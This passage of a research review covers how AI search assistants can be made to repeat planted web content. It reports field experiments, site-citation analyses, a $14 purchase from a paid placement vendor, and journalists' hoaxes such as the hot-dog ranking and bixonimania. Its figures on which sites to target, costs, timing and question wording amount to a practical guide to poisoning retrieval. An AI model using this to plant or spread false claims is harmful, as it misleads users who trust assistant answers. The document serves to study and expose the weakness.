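| Breaking news | 44 of 90 (49%) |
| Strategic new terms | 33 of 99 (33%) |
| Outdated terms | 31 of 108 (29%) |
| Fragmented concepts | 29 of 108 (27%) |
| Problematic queries | 19 of 99 (19%) |

In the regression, only breaking news and problematic queries differed clearly from the average, with odds ratios of 3.57 and 0.29. Guerra and colleagues hypothesize that breaking-news pages benefited from being recent and linked to a real event, and that loaded questions made the assistants more cautious. The breaking-news pages also carried an author, a date and a place, which the design didn't require of the other pages, so the format may have helped too.

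The "news" was mostly trade fairs and conferences. The only exception was a page that attached a silly claim about acrylic nails to the heavily covered Epstein files, and it got into one of nine answers. A single page is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with real coverage displacing a planted page. Attackers who exploit a disaster or a shooting would have to compete with real coverage within hours.

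Planted pages on the old domain still got into 16 of 36 answers to loaded questions, compared with 3 of 36 for submitted pages on new domains. One page on the old domain, which claimed that companies set marketing budgets by how excited their teams feel, got into 8 of 9 answers. The 5G page, on the same domain, got into none. Real conspiracy theories about 5G have attracted a lot of debunking, so that subject probably already had substantial coverage.

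Of the 41 pages on the old domain or submitted to Google, 33 got into at least one of their nine answers, but 17 pages accounted for 115 of the 156 successes. A page about green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi got into all nine answers, while a page on the old domain about the return of infrared file transfer between phones got into none. An attacker would have trouble predicting which subject will work.

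Trying several subjects is cheap, however. The study's pages cost about $19 each on average, and 33 of these 41 appeared in at least one answer, which works out to about $24 per page that appeared. An attacker could skip most of the measurement included in the $1,080 total, but that total probably excludes the researchers' time and the value of the existing site they used.

### Optimised wording made no detectable difference

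Marketers sell advice on generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing or placing content so that AI-generated answers use it. Before the field experiment, Guerra and colleagues tested 15 features that earlier work had linked to success. They gave ChatGPT 282 questions from the BrowseComp benchmark and compared 894 relevant pages it retrieved with 4,153 it didn't.

Pages that used accurate technical terms had 2.3 times the odds of retrieval, pages with statistics had 2.1 times, and pages with links to sources in the text had 1.3 times. Fluently written pages had lower odds of retrieval, with an odds ratio of 0.67. An early summary made no difference to retrieval but was associated with 1.3 times the odds of citation once ChatGPT had retrieved the page.

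These associations may not be causal. Pages full of technical terms and figures may do well because they come from specialised sites that cover the subject properly. If so, adding terms and figures to a thin page wouldn't help much.

The field experiment tested five of the features by including all of them on 46 pages and leaving them all out of the other 10. The features didn't improve the success rate, and their estimated effect was slightly negative. This makes sense for a subject nobody has covered, because a page that an assistant finds has little competition. Style may matter more when many other pages cover the same subject.

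A test for small effects limited the features' possible effect on the odds to a factor of 1.5 either side of the midpoint between the two groups, so the odds in one group could still be up to 2.25 times those in the other. Even this limit is probably too tight, because the smaller group had only ten pages and the subjects varied so much. All 56 pages were well-made articles that named their subject in the title, so the experiment did not test careless ones.

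### Sceptical questions and warnings

Users had little control over whether the planted page got in. Overall, Gemini included it in 33% of answers, and ChatGPT and Sonar Pro each included it in 30%. Neither the choice of assistant nor the tone of the question had a statistically significant effect. But tone did affect whether the answer carried a warning, and the two results are more informative together:

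| Tone of the question | Planted page cited, used or listed | Planted page cited or used without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 of 168 (34%) | 41 of 168 (24%) |
| Neutral | 52 of 168 (31%) | 42 of 168 (25%) |
| Sceptical | 47 of 168 (28%) | 26 of 168 (15%) |

Guerra and colleagues conclude that scepticism helps only weakly. That is right about keeping the page out of the answer, but a user who sounds doubtful still seems noticeably less likely to get the claim without a caveat.

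Across all tones, only 40 of the 149 answers that cited or used the page (26.8%) included a warning. Any hedge near the citation counted as a warning, even a remark that a claim wasn't widely covered. ChatGPT warned in 33% of these answers, Sonar Pro in 31% and Gemini in 18%. A sceptical question to ChatGPT produced the highest rate, 54%, but that was only 7 of 13 answers.

Answers about breaking-news voids were more likely than average to carry a warning, which offsets some of that strategy's advantage. Warnings were less common than average in answers about outdated terms, possibly because a new meaning for a real term is harder for an assistant to identify as doubtful.

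Ordinary search engines have rarely warned people about data voids either. For *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) searched Google for 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, in three rounds from October 2023 to September 2024. About 1% of the queries produced a warning banner, and nearly all of those banners were only notices that Google hadn't found a good match. A banner about unreliable results appeared on 0.021% of queries in the first round and on none in the last. Google seems to have dropped it around August 2024, although the results for many of the queries that had triggered it were still poor.

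Most of those queries weren't data voids, so the 1% can't be compared with the assistants' 26.8%. Robertson and colleagues also trained a model to find data voids filled with low-quality results, and it identified 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. By that estimate, Google showed warnings for 2% or 3% of them. The assistants did better than that, if the two measures are comparable at all, but a search engine shows users a list of results, so they can see how thin the results are.

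### Getting people to ask the question

Every success rate in the experiment applies only to users who ask about the attacker's subject in roughly the attacker's words, because the researchers wrote the questions while looking at the planted claims. Adding two more phrases from the page to the neutral questions raised the success rate from 31% to 39%. Asking the assistant to look for newer discussions raised it only to 34%. An attacker therefore benefits from teaching people the page's wording, and a user who asks in different words may not get the page.

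Manipulators do try to get people to search for particular terms. Robertson and colleagues collected their queries from posts that told readers to search for something. After a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, people used Twitter and Reddit to link the town's name to the left-wing movement Antifa. Golebiewski and boyd report that they influenced the first page of search results within hours. Neither case shows what share of the people who see such a prompt then search.

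People who search online to check a false claim may end up more convinced of it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments. In one, Americans judged a false or misleading news article, searched online, and judged it again. Among those who had first judged it correctly, 17.6% changed their minds and called it true, while only 5.8% of those who had first believed it changed their minds the other way. The study tested ordinary search engines. It also told people to search, so its figures don't measure how often anyone would check a claim unprompted.

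Suppose a post about an invented term reaches 10,000 people and one in 500, or 20 people, asks an assistant about it. If the page is on a site like the experiment's old domain, about 11 of the 20 would get an answer that includes it. The page would have cost under $2 per answer, but the attacker would also have to pay to reach the 10,000 people, which could easily cost more than the page.

Guerra and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they planted only one page per subject. That's reasonable within a data void, since in Chen and colleagues' experiment on altered search results, several apparently independent pages persuaded Gemini 3 Flash more often than one did. It isn't a lower bound for other subjects. The researchers didn't plant pages on well-covered subjects for comparison, partly because false pages about something like vaccines could do harm, so the experiment can't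 show how much the void contributed to the success. Researchers also disagree about how much data voids explain why chatbots sometimes repeat Russian propaganda.

OpenAI and Google have since replaced the models in the experiment. Newer models may be less likely to repeat a claim from a single source, but the laboratory tests of planted text showed no steady improvement from one model to the next. The zero result for unsubmitted pages may hold longer than the other figures, because even a better model can't repeat a page that its search doesn't find.

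## Field experiment: posts on sites that assistants already cite

An attacker without an established website can post on blogging platforms, question-and-answer sites and video sites, which search engines already index. Liu and colleagues, at Fudan University, identified the sites that ten assistants cite most, tested how easily a new account can post on them, and then published articles there, most of them on invented subjects. In their main test, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker. In a second test, with ten more invented subjects, the rates were 32.4% and 28.8%.

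### Which sites the ten assistants cite

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese assistants (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). They asked 30 questions each about product recommendations, news, opinions and technical matters. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 sites. Grok supplied more than a third of these citations because it averaged 52 per question, compared with 6.5 for Qwen. The figures for each assistant are therefore more informative than the totals.

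Some assistants rely heavily on a few sites. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, took 70.8% of its citations from 20 sites and 20.0% from just one, Baidu's blogging platform Baijiahao. DeepSeek took only 20.5% from its top 20, and ChatGPT's most-cited site, Wikipedia, supplied 3.2% of its citations. For the median assistant, the top 20 sites supplied 46.8% of citations on product questions and 30.7% on news questions, so someone selling a product can guess where to post more easily than someone planting a news story.

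Assistants differ in which sites they cite most. The closest match was between Google AI and Grok, which shared eight of their ten most-cited sites. The average overlap between two assistants works out to six or seven of their top 20 sites, so a post aimed at one assistant may never reach another. Even for two Google products, AI Overviews and Gemini, Grossman and colleagues found that on average only 11% of the pages cited by either for a question were cited by both. All ten assistants in the Fudan study did cite a few of the same sites, including SMZDM, a Chinese shopping-advice site.

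Three of the Chinese assistants gave their owners' sites a larger share of citations than the other assistants did. Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from Baidu's sites, Doubao 25.9% from ByteDance's and Yuanbao 14.2% from Tencent's. Those shares are 13.7, 13.5 and 6.3 times what the same sites received from the other assistants. The multiples are probably too high, because the comparison includes four assistants that mostly cite English-language sites. The owners may also be able to index pages that they keep from rivals' crawlers, so the pattern needn't mean deliberate favouritism. The pattern is milder at Google, where Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cite google.com and youtube.com more often than Google's ordinary results do.

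A larger study supports this finding for China. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 160,860 citations from Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen. The Doubao app took 28.6% of its citations from a single site, while DeepSeek's top site supplied about 5%. The researchers work for a company connected to the GEO trade, though it's hard to see why that would bias this count. They also had a language model grade how much each answer used each cited page, and it found little identifiable use for more than half of the citations.

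### How easily a stranger can post there

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to register three accounts on each of 22 widely cited sites and to publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen of the sites had low or medium barriers to both registering and posting. On 18 of the 22, posts went through review within minutes or with no visible delay.

The other seven were harder to post on. CSDN, Toutiao and Reddit restrict new accounts, and Reddit is also strict about deleting posts. Sohu and NetEase require real-name identification, Yahoo takes articles only from partner media, and Sina Blog blocked registration.

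A high barrier on this scale doesn't necessarily stop an attacker. Sohu and CSDN were two of the three sites that worked best in the main test. An identity check takes away the attacker's anonymity but costs no money, and CSDN's limit of two posts a day hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one post.

The researchers picked candidate sites that seemed to accept posts, so 15 out of 22 also doesn't measure the share of all cited sites that are easy to post on. A better estimate comes from each assistant's ten most-cited sites, of which an average of 8.2 let ordinary users publish something. But this still counts sites rather than pages. A professional news article and a stranger's post on Sohu both count as Sohu, so these figures don't show how many citations went to strangers' posts.

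### How the researchers traced their own text

The main test used three subjects. The first was an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to stop bubbles forming in fuel tanks in near-weightlessness. The second was a real matter of opinion, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The third was an invented split keyboard. Each article contained markers such as a made-up institute, a report number or a precise percentage.

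Before publishing, Liu and colleagues asked all ten assistants about each subject $t$ and calculated what they call prior knowledge density:

$$\mathrm{PKD}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i(t).$$

Here $N$ is the number of assistants, and $S_i(t)$ is 1 if assistant $i$ made at least one specific factual claim about the subject and 0 otherwise. Two researchers labelled the answers. A subject needed a score below 0.05 to qualify. With ten assistants the score moves in steps of 0.1, so one assistant making a specific claim was enough to disqualify a subject.

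Many people have already written about AI and programmers, so for that subject the researchers checked whether any assistant already produced the markers. They also searched the web for the markers. Given these checks, a marker in a later answer is good evidence that the assistant got it from a planted article, either directly or through another page that copied it.

The list of markers for the invented concept included its name, which an assistant could repeat from the question without having read anything. This possible flaw doesn't matter much, because if such repetition had counted, nearly every answer would have contained a marker. The researchers recorded no markers from Perplexity, even though it cited the articles on the concept in 37% of its answers once it had found them.

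### The main test

For each assistant, Liu and colleagues chose the site it cited most among those where they could post. Some assistants had the same top site, which left nine: Baijiahao, WeChat Official Account, CSDN, SMZDM, Zhihu, Sohu, YouTube, Douyin and Medium. The researchers had ChatGPT draft the articles, edited them, and published one per subject on each site, 27 in all. They then asked each assistant five questions per subject every day for a week and collected 1,004 answers. Of these, 176 (17.5%) cited a planted article and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker.

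The paper's much higher figures for the invented concept, 62.9% cited and 32.2% with a marker, cover only the answers after first citation. The paper doesn't give the total number of answers per subject, but there can't have been more than 350, so there must have been at least 304. That is enough to estimate the ordinary citation rates in the third column:

| Subject | Assistants that cited an article | Cited, all answers | Cited, after first citation | Marker, after first citation |
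|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 37–42% | 62.9% (129 of 205) | 32.2% (66 of 205) |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | about 5% | 18.8% (16 of 85) | 3.5% (3 of 85) |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 9–10% | 36.5% (31 of 85) | 4.7% (4 of 85) |

The rate for the concept falls from 62.9% to about 40% when it includes the days before the first citation and the two assistants that never cited an article. Including the two weaker subjects as well lowers it to 17.5%.

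Starting the count on a day with a citation also guarantees each assistant at least one success. This matters for Yuanbao, whose 100% citation rate comes from five answers. The overall effect is small, since removing one citation and one answer for each of the eight assistants lowers the rate from 62.9% to 61.4%.

On the invented concept, Doubao cited an article in 86% of its answers after the first citation and repeated a marker in 66%. Grok cited an article in 94% and repeated a marker in 53%. DeepSeek never cited anything in the test.

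ChatGPT, Google AI and Perplexity cited planted articles 39 times across all three subjects, but only four of their answers after the first citation contained a marker. Seven of the nine sites were Chinese, and the nine didn't include Reddit, the site that Google AI and Grok cited most. So the main test is better evidence about Chinese assistants than about Western ones, although Grok is an exception.

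Only Qwen, Wenxin and Perplexity cited the opinion articles. Doubao, Qwen and Wenxin cited the keyboard articles fairly often but almost never repeated the invented claims, probably because they could answer from pages about real keyboards.

### Ten more invented subjects

Three subjects are too few to show how often this works, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten new ones, including a theme park, a television show, a soymilk stall and a toy. For each subject, they posted one article on Sohu, one on YouTube and one on CSDN. They asked every assistant three questions per subject each day for a week and collected 2,100 answers. Of these, 680 (32.4%) cited an article and 604 (28.8%) repeated a marker.

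Nine of the ten subjects produced at least one citation or marker, though this is a generous definition of success because one answer out of 210 is enough. The only subject that produced neither was a scented storage box, apparently because the assistants misread its name and answered about something else.

The repeat looks more successful than the main test mainly because all its subjects were invented. Its 32.4% is slightly below the roughly 40% for the main test's invented concept, which had nine articles instead of three. The researchers also picked the three sites that had worked best in the main test.

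The paper gives a margin of error of ±2 percentage points for the 32.4% citation rate, but this treats all 2,100 answers as independent. Rates for individual subjects ranged from 0% to 58%. With the subject as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval is about 21% to 44%. The three household products (the storage box, a smart-home device and the toy) averaged 15%, while the other seven subjects averaged 40%. Three products are weak evidence of a pattern, though the keyboard also had a low citation rate.

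The average also hides how uneven the risk is for users. In 51 of the 100 combinations of subject and assistant, the assistant never cited an article all week. In the other 49, 66% of the assistant's answers cited one. Someone who asks an assistant that has found the articles will probably get one of them, and asking again is unlikely to help. DeepSeek cited none of the articles here either, so its users won't get them.

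Markers were also much more common relative to citations than in the main test. There were 89 answers with a marker for every 100 with a citation, compared with about 51 for the invented concept after first citation. This may be because the soymilk stall's markers included its price and opening hours, which an assistant would naturally give to anyone asking about a shop. An assistant has less reason to quote the report number of an engineering paper.

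### How quickly citations appear, and what deletion does

Liu and colleagues followed the 27 articles from the main test for 15 days. Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day after publication and reached 34 citations a day by the tenth. At five questions a day, that is nearly seven citations per answer, so a user would have seen several apparently separate sources agreeing. Citations in ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days to build up. Qwen never cited the concept, although it cited the articles on the other two subjects on the first day.

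After day 11 the researchers deleted all their articles. The opinion citations were gone by day 12, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the concept when the test ended on day 15. A few other assistants also kept citing deleted articles at a low level. Citations of the keyboard articles shifted from Qwen to Doubao and Yuanbao, which presumably still had copies in an index or a cache.

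Four days is a short follow-up, but a separate experiment found the same thing over two weeks. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), researchers built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave every visiting crawler a different set of details. They waited two months, confirmed that 18 of 22 chatbots could return the details, and took half the sites offline. Two weeks later, at least 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Duck.ai was among those that had stopped.

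The questions in that experiment included instructions to search and requests for specific details, so ordinary users would see old content less often. Still, assistants may keep repeating a planted post for at least a couple of weeks after a site removes it. An attacker on a site with slow moderators might not need the post to stay up for long.

DeepSeek returned nothing about the invented websites either. It isn't clear why, since both citation studies found that it draws on an unusually wide range of sites. It may add new pages slowly, or it may not rely on any one site enough to give attackers a target.

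### One well-placed post against many others

Liu and colleagues wrote five matched pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations. One article in each pair went on a site that the assistants often cite, and the other on a site that they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first.

The researchers then kept adding articles on the less-cited site to see how many it would take to get noticed. In the best case, the first sign came only after 20 articles. In the worst, 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress blog drew no citations in a week. One post on a favoured site therefore did better than 20 or more elsewhere, at least at getting noticed.

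These numbers don't show how many articles on a less-cited site would match one on a site that assistants cite more often. The two articles in a pair contradicted each other, so the articles on the less-cited site had to compete with one that assistants had already found. The WordPress result may also be due more to indexing than to assistants' preference for certain sites. Guerra and colleagues got pages on new domains into answers only when they had submitted the pages to Google, and the Fudan paper doesn't mention submitting the blog to any search engine. If no search engine had found the blog, publishing 400 articles there instead of 40 would have made no difference.

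A different test varied the number of articles on a single favoured site, Sohu. It used six invented subjects, all parts of a futuristic military suit, and gave each a different number of articles:

| Articles on the subject | Citations | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.0 |
| 15 | 98 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 128 | 6.4 |

Publishing twenty times as many articles was associated with 5.3 times as many citations. Each row covers a different subject, published at a different time, so citations may have jumped between one article and two only because the second subject was easier to get cited. The scented storage box shows how much a name alone can affect the result.

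Citations can increase faster than the number of users who see planted content, because one answer can cite several of the articles. If the researchers put the five questions to each assistant once, as their description suggests, there were 50 answers per subject, and a single article would have appeared in 24 of them. ChatGPT and Qwen never cited any of the articles, so at most 40 answers could have cited one, 1.7 times as many as the single article reached. An attacker who paid for 19 more articles would mostly get repeat citations in answers that one article had already reached. The repetition might still make the claim more convincing, as it did in the experiments where software added several agreeing pages to the search results.

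### What a one-week test can miss

Most of these results come from the first seven days after publication, so they could miss posts that assistants started using later. On day 25 of the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, ChatGPT used their indexed pages in about 40% of answers. In the first week of the Fudan study, ChatGPT cited the invented concept in about 20% of answers. The two studies used different sites and subjects, but the longer wait may explain some of the gap.

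The age of the pages that assistants normally cite also suggests that a week is probably a fairer test of Doubao than of ChatGPT. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a median age of 8.0 months for ChatGPT and 5.1 months for Claude. For the four Chinese assistants, Zhen and colleagues fitted a curve in which citations halve with every 39 days of a page's age on time-sensitive questions and every 68 days on others. The half-life of such a curve is also the median age, so the Chinese assistants seem to cite much newer pages.

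A short test also can't show how long assistants keep citing a successful article. Chen and Koudas followed citations for 90 days and looked at why some pages on a website get cited more than others. Within a two-week period, about two-thirds of those differences were repeatable. Two weeks later, 40% of the differences still held for ChatGPT, 47% for Gemini and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 14%, 29% and 0%. Their pages covered a competitive commercial subject, where new pages keep appearing. An article about something nobody else has written about may well last longer, but the Fudan researchers deleted theirs after 11 days, too soon to find out.

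### The $14 purchase

In the tests so far, the researchers did the posting themselves. To see what an outsider could buy, they also invented a medical-imaging technique called PedoSAT and approached a GEO vendor as researchers who wanted publicity for a new paper. They picked the cheapest option, which was $14. The vendor also sold a $70 self-service package and a managed one for $140 a year.

The payment went through at 18:16. By 18:44, the vendor had published 13 posts: five on Sohu, four on Toutiao, two on the news site Yidianzixun, and one each on Zhihu and CSDN. At 19:44, 88 minutes after the payment, Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated its markers.

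The price works out to $1.08 per post. The four Toutiao posts are the best value, because Toutiao doesn't let new accounts publish. At that price, the three articles for each subject in the ten-subject test would have cost $3.23, or about $3.60 per subject that appeared in at least one answer. This is a rough lower estimate, since a third of those articles were on YouTube, which the vendor didn't offer in this package.

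One purchase is too few to estimate a useful success rate, because with one success in one attempt the exact 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. The test also covered only one vendor and an empty subject. Checking stopped at 19:44, so the test can't show whether Doubao was still citing the post the next morning or whether other assistants ever cited it.

The experiment shows that the whole chain can work, and faster than a moderator is likely to react. The vendor's posts were also harder to remove than the researchers' own, because the researchers did not control the vendor's accounts and could only ask the vendor and the sites to take the posts down.

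The vendor was cheap compared with the companies that advertise openly. Liu and colleagues looked at 13 GEO providers, eight selling in China and five in English-speaking markets. Eight of the 13 published a starting price. The prices ran from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China, and from $29 to $2,500 a month in English-speaking markets. Providers claimed from 5 to 800 clients. The researchers didn't test any of these services, so the prices and client numbers are the companies' own claims.

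The prices also cover different services. All five English-market companies offered to monitor AI answers and help write content, but none advertised placing posts on other people's sites, so the $29 a month buys something closer to a monitoring dashboard. Only Chinese providers advertised placement, three according to the paper's text and six according to its table. Buyers in China's wider paid-placement trade can pay for the post itself, and Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) describes a sharply growing risk of abuse in that trade.

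## Single demonstrations by journalists, engineers and marketers

The $14 purchase was one attempt on one invented subject. Much of the publicity about planted content comes from similar tests, in which someone makes up a fact, publishes it and shows assistants repeating it. A few of these tests used methods that the larger experiments didn't, such as editing Wikipedia.

### A hot-dog contest that never took place

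In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, for eating 7.5 hot dogs at an invented South Dakota championship. Within 24 hours, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not, according to Germain's article, as quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026). Their answers sometimes included a note that the ranking might be a joke. After Germain added to the page that it wasn't satire, the assistants seemed to treat it as more serious for a while.

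Despite Schneier's title, the assistants almost certainly got the page from a search and not from their training data.

The 20 minutes cover only the writing. Germain already had a website, although he says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that it doesn't get much traffic. Someone without a site would first have had to set one up and get a search engine to find it.

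Claude may have read the page and rejected it, or its search may not have found the page yet. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* mentions both possibilities, and a single test can't distinguish between them. Gizmodo also checked how often people searched Google for the subject and found a flat line. Germain therefore had no audience for his uncontested subject until the BBC published his article.

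Later checks found the answers partly corrected. When Gizmodo asked which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, AI Overviews answered that none were known for it. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking of other journalists and, when Gizmodo pressed for real information, said Germain's title came from a single misleading or humorous source. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) also reported that ChatGPT was no longer using the page by February 23. But The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026), published a day later, reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews. The wording of the question may explain the difference.

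The corrections may be due to publicity rather than new caution about thin sources. After the BBC article, a search for the contest returned pages explaining that it was fake. Germain had also written a page about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping, which seems to have drawn less coverage. When Scientific American's interviewer searched for that subject during their conversation, AI Overviews described two of the invented officers as real.

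Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that ranked her first, but the assistant still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his own page, the BBC article and several blog posts all repeated his claim, even though the BBC article called it false. Unlike Germain's original page, hers had to compete with others on the subject.

### A Wikipedia edit that lasted more than a year

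In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, security engineer Ron Stoner describes inventing a world championship for the real card game 6 Nimmt! He registered 6nimmt.com for about $12 and posted a press release there, written by a language model, saying he had won the title in Munich in January 2025. He then added a paragraph to the game's Wikipedia article, citing only the press release. All of this took about 20 minutes. When he asked a few assistants who the champion was, several named him. Stoner doesn't report a success rate or how soon the first assistant picked up the claim. The Register covered the experiment on April 29, 2026, in *Yet another experiment proves it's too damn simple*.

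An assistant that searched for the champion could find two pages that agreed, both written by Stoner. A second page helped in Chen and colleagues' tests on Gemini 3 Flash, and it may have helped here. Stoner didn't try the website or the edit alone, so nobody knows whether he needed both.

Stoner's test is most useful as evidence about moderation. In the experiments that altered search results, researchers assumed that an edit would stay up. Stoner's edit stayed up from early 2025 until minutes after he published his account. It was one paragraph in an article about a card game, where few editors are likely to check a new claim. A false paragraph about a head of state would probably not last as long. Stoner doesn't say whether the assistants stopped naming him once the paragraph was gone, and the deletion tests in the last section suggest that some may have continued for a while.

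### An invented disease that researchers cited

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented a disease called "bixonimania", a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 they described it in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. In April 2024, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all treating it as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

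Anyone who read the papers could tell they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contained an explicit statement that it was made up.

This test is more worrying than the hot dog test because some of the answers came from questions that didn't name the disease, so a person with sore eyes could receive a diagnosis of bixonimania without having heard of it. Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that a description of red eyelids first produced conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. The invented disease came up only after the conversation had ruled those out and turned to screen time.

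*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in a paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, which retracted it after the hoax came to light. Their paper gave the hoax a free supporting source, whereas Stoner had to write his own. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made the disease look more real to the models. That's plausible, though she gives no counts of answers from before and after. The preprint server has since removed both preprints.

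She designed the test to show how text gets into training data. But the answers appeared within a few months of publication, so at least the early ones more likely came from search.

### Eight tools and a paperweight maker

The most detailed of these demonstrations comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei and built its website in about an hour. He asked eight AI tools 56 questions about the company, using APIs for all the tools except Google's AI Mode.

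Then he added an official FAQ that denied various rumours, along with three planted stories that contradicted it and each other. One was a blog post full of celebrity endorsements, and another was a question-and-answer session on Reddit with a supposed insider. The third was an "investigation" on Medium that debunked some of the other false claims and slipped in new ones, including a founder named Jennifer Lawson and a warehouse in Portland. He asked the same 56 questions again. Makosiewicz gives error rates for only some of the tools:

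| Tool | With only the company's site online | After the FAQ and three planted stories |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 | 53 or 54 of 56 answers right (4–5% wrong) | Planted claims in under 7% of answers |
| Perplexity | About 40% wrong | Planted claims in about 37–39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Often doubted that the company existed | Planted claims in about 37–39% |
| Google AI Mode | Often doubted that the company existed | Repeated the Medium and Reddit stories (no rate) |
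| Grok 4 | Mixed right answers with inventions | Repeated planted founders, cities and figures (no rate) |
| Copilot | Coped with neutral questions but not leading ones | Blended all three stories (no rate) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Said the company didn't exist | Still said the company didn't exist |

Makosiewicz calls Perplexity "fully manipulated", but by his own figures more than 60% of its answers contained no planted claim. Perplexity's two rates also measure different things, since the first counts any invention, including many errors that came from confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Claude never used any of the pages, so its clean record is no evidence that it would have judged them well.

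The test took two months, but Makosiewicz doesn't report how quickly each tool picked up the planted stories. Gemini and AI Mode couldn't find the company's site in the first round, even though Google had indexed it a couple of weeks earlier.

### Montti's objection

Makosiewicz concluded that AI search favors the most detailed story, even if it's false. Roger Montti disputed this in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* (December 28, 2025, according to PPC Land). Montti argues that Xarumei had no history, links or reviews, so an assistant had no reason to treat its website as more official than the Medium post. In its FAQ, the company mostly declined to give details such as staff numbers, while the planted stories supplied them. Of the 56 questions, 49 were leading, such as a request for the defect rate of the company's glass paperweights, which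 assumes that the product exists and has defects.

He is right that the test can't show how assistants treat an established company, because a single Medium post would have to outweigh years of coverage. The FAQ is also a serious flaw, because assistants will repeat a page that answers the question over one that doesn't, whichever is true. To test whether assistants favor detailed claims over true ones, Makosiewicz would have needed an FAQ as specific as the planted stories.

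The three stories in the test named different cities and founders, so at most one could have been right, and a user told that Jennifer Lawson runs a workshop in Portland got a false answer presented as fact. Montti therefore goes too far when he says that the test contained no truths or lies. According to Makosiewicz, Perplexity insisted that Xarumei made smartphones. Montti suggests that it deserves credit for guessing that the user had misspelled Xiaomi, which would be fair if it had asked the user about the spelling instead.

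The leading questions can't explain the main result either. Makosiewicz asked the same questions in both rounds, and Gemini's answers went from expressing doubt about the company to describing its staff. ChatGPT got the same questions and cited the FAQ in 84% of its answers. The questions do make the rates less representative of ordinary use, since few shoppers would ask about a defect rate unprompted. But someone who had just read a rumour might, and an attacker would want to reach that person.

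### Questions that already name the invention

In a 2026 test by Search Engine Land, a trade publication, Bogdan Babiak's team began publishing content about a fictional brand in March and tracked it for a month in ChatGPT, AI Overviews, AI Mode, Perplexity and Gemini, according to Searchless' *Can a Fake Brand Win in AI Search?*. Nearly all of the brand's visibility came from questions that named it. It rarely appeared when someone asked for the best product of its kind. It would need to appear in those answers to win new customers, because people don't ask about a brand they've never heard of.

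It's unclear how new the websites were. The Marketing Tutor's *The Experiment That Proved AI Visibility Search Rewards Availability Over Truth* (2026) attributes the test to SE Ranking, a search-software company, and describes a 16-month project with 20 websites that began in November 2024. That project would have ended in March 2026, so the two accounts may describe successive stages. If the team put the brand on those older sites, it had a head start over a newcomer.

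The other successes follow the same pattern. Hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists, the 6 Nimmt! championship or Xarumei, and bixonimania came up last when real diagnoses were available. This agrees with the field experiment on subjects with little or no other coverage, where the planted page got into 31% of answers.

Lawrence Hitches, who works for the Australian agency StudioHawk, published a list of the best search-marketing agencies in Sydney that included his own website. He writes in Search Engine Land's *What 4 AI search experiments reveal about attribution and buying decisions* that within two weeks his site was appearing in several AI tools for such questions. He thought StudioHawk's reputation might have helped, so he tried again with a basic website for a fake landscaping business and a list of the best landscapers in Melbourne. That list also appeared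 within two weeks. Hitches ran both tests in August 2025, and a search for Sydney agencies in January 2026 still gave similar results.

Sydney has many real agencies and Melbourne many real landscapers, so the web already had material on both subjects. There may still have been little to compete with his lists, because many businesses have websites but few independent writers rank them. Hitches gives no count of questions or answers, so his lists might have appeared in most answers or in very few.

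### The failures that nobody publishes

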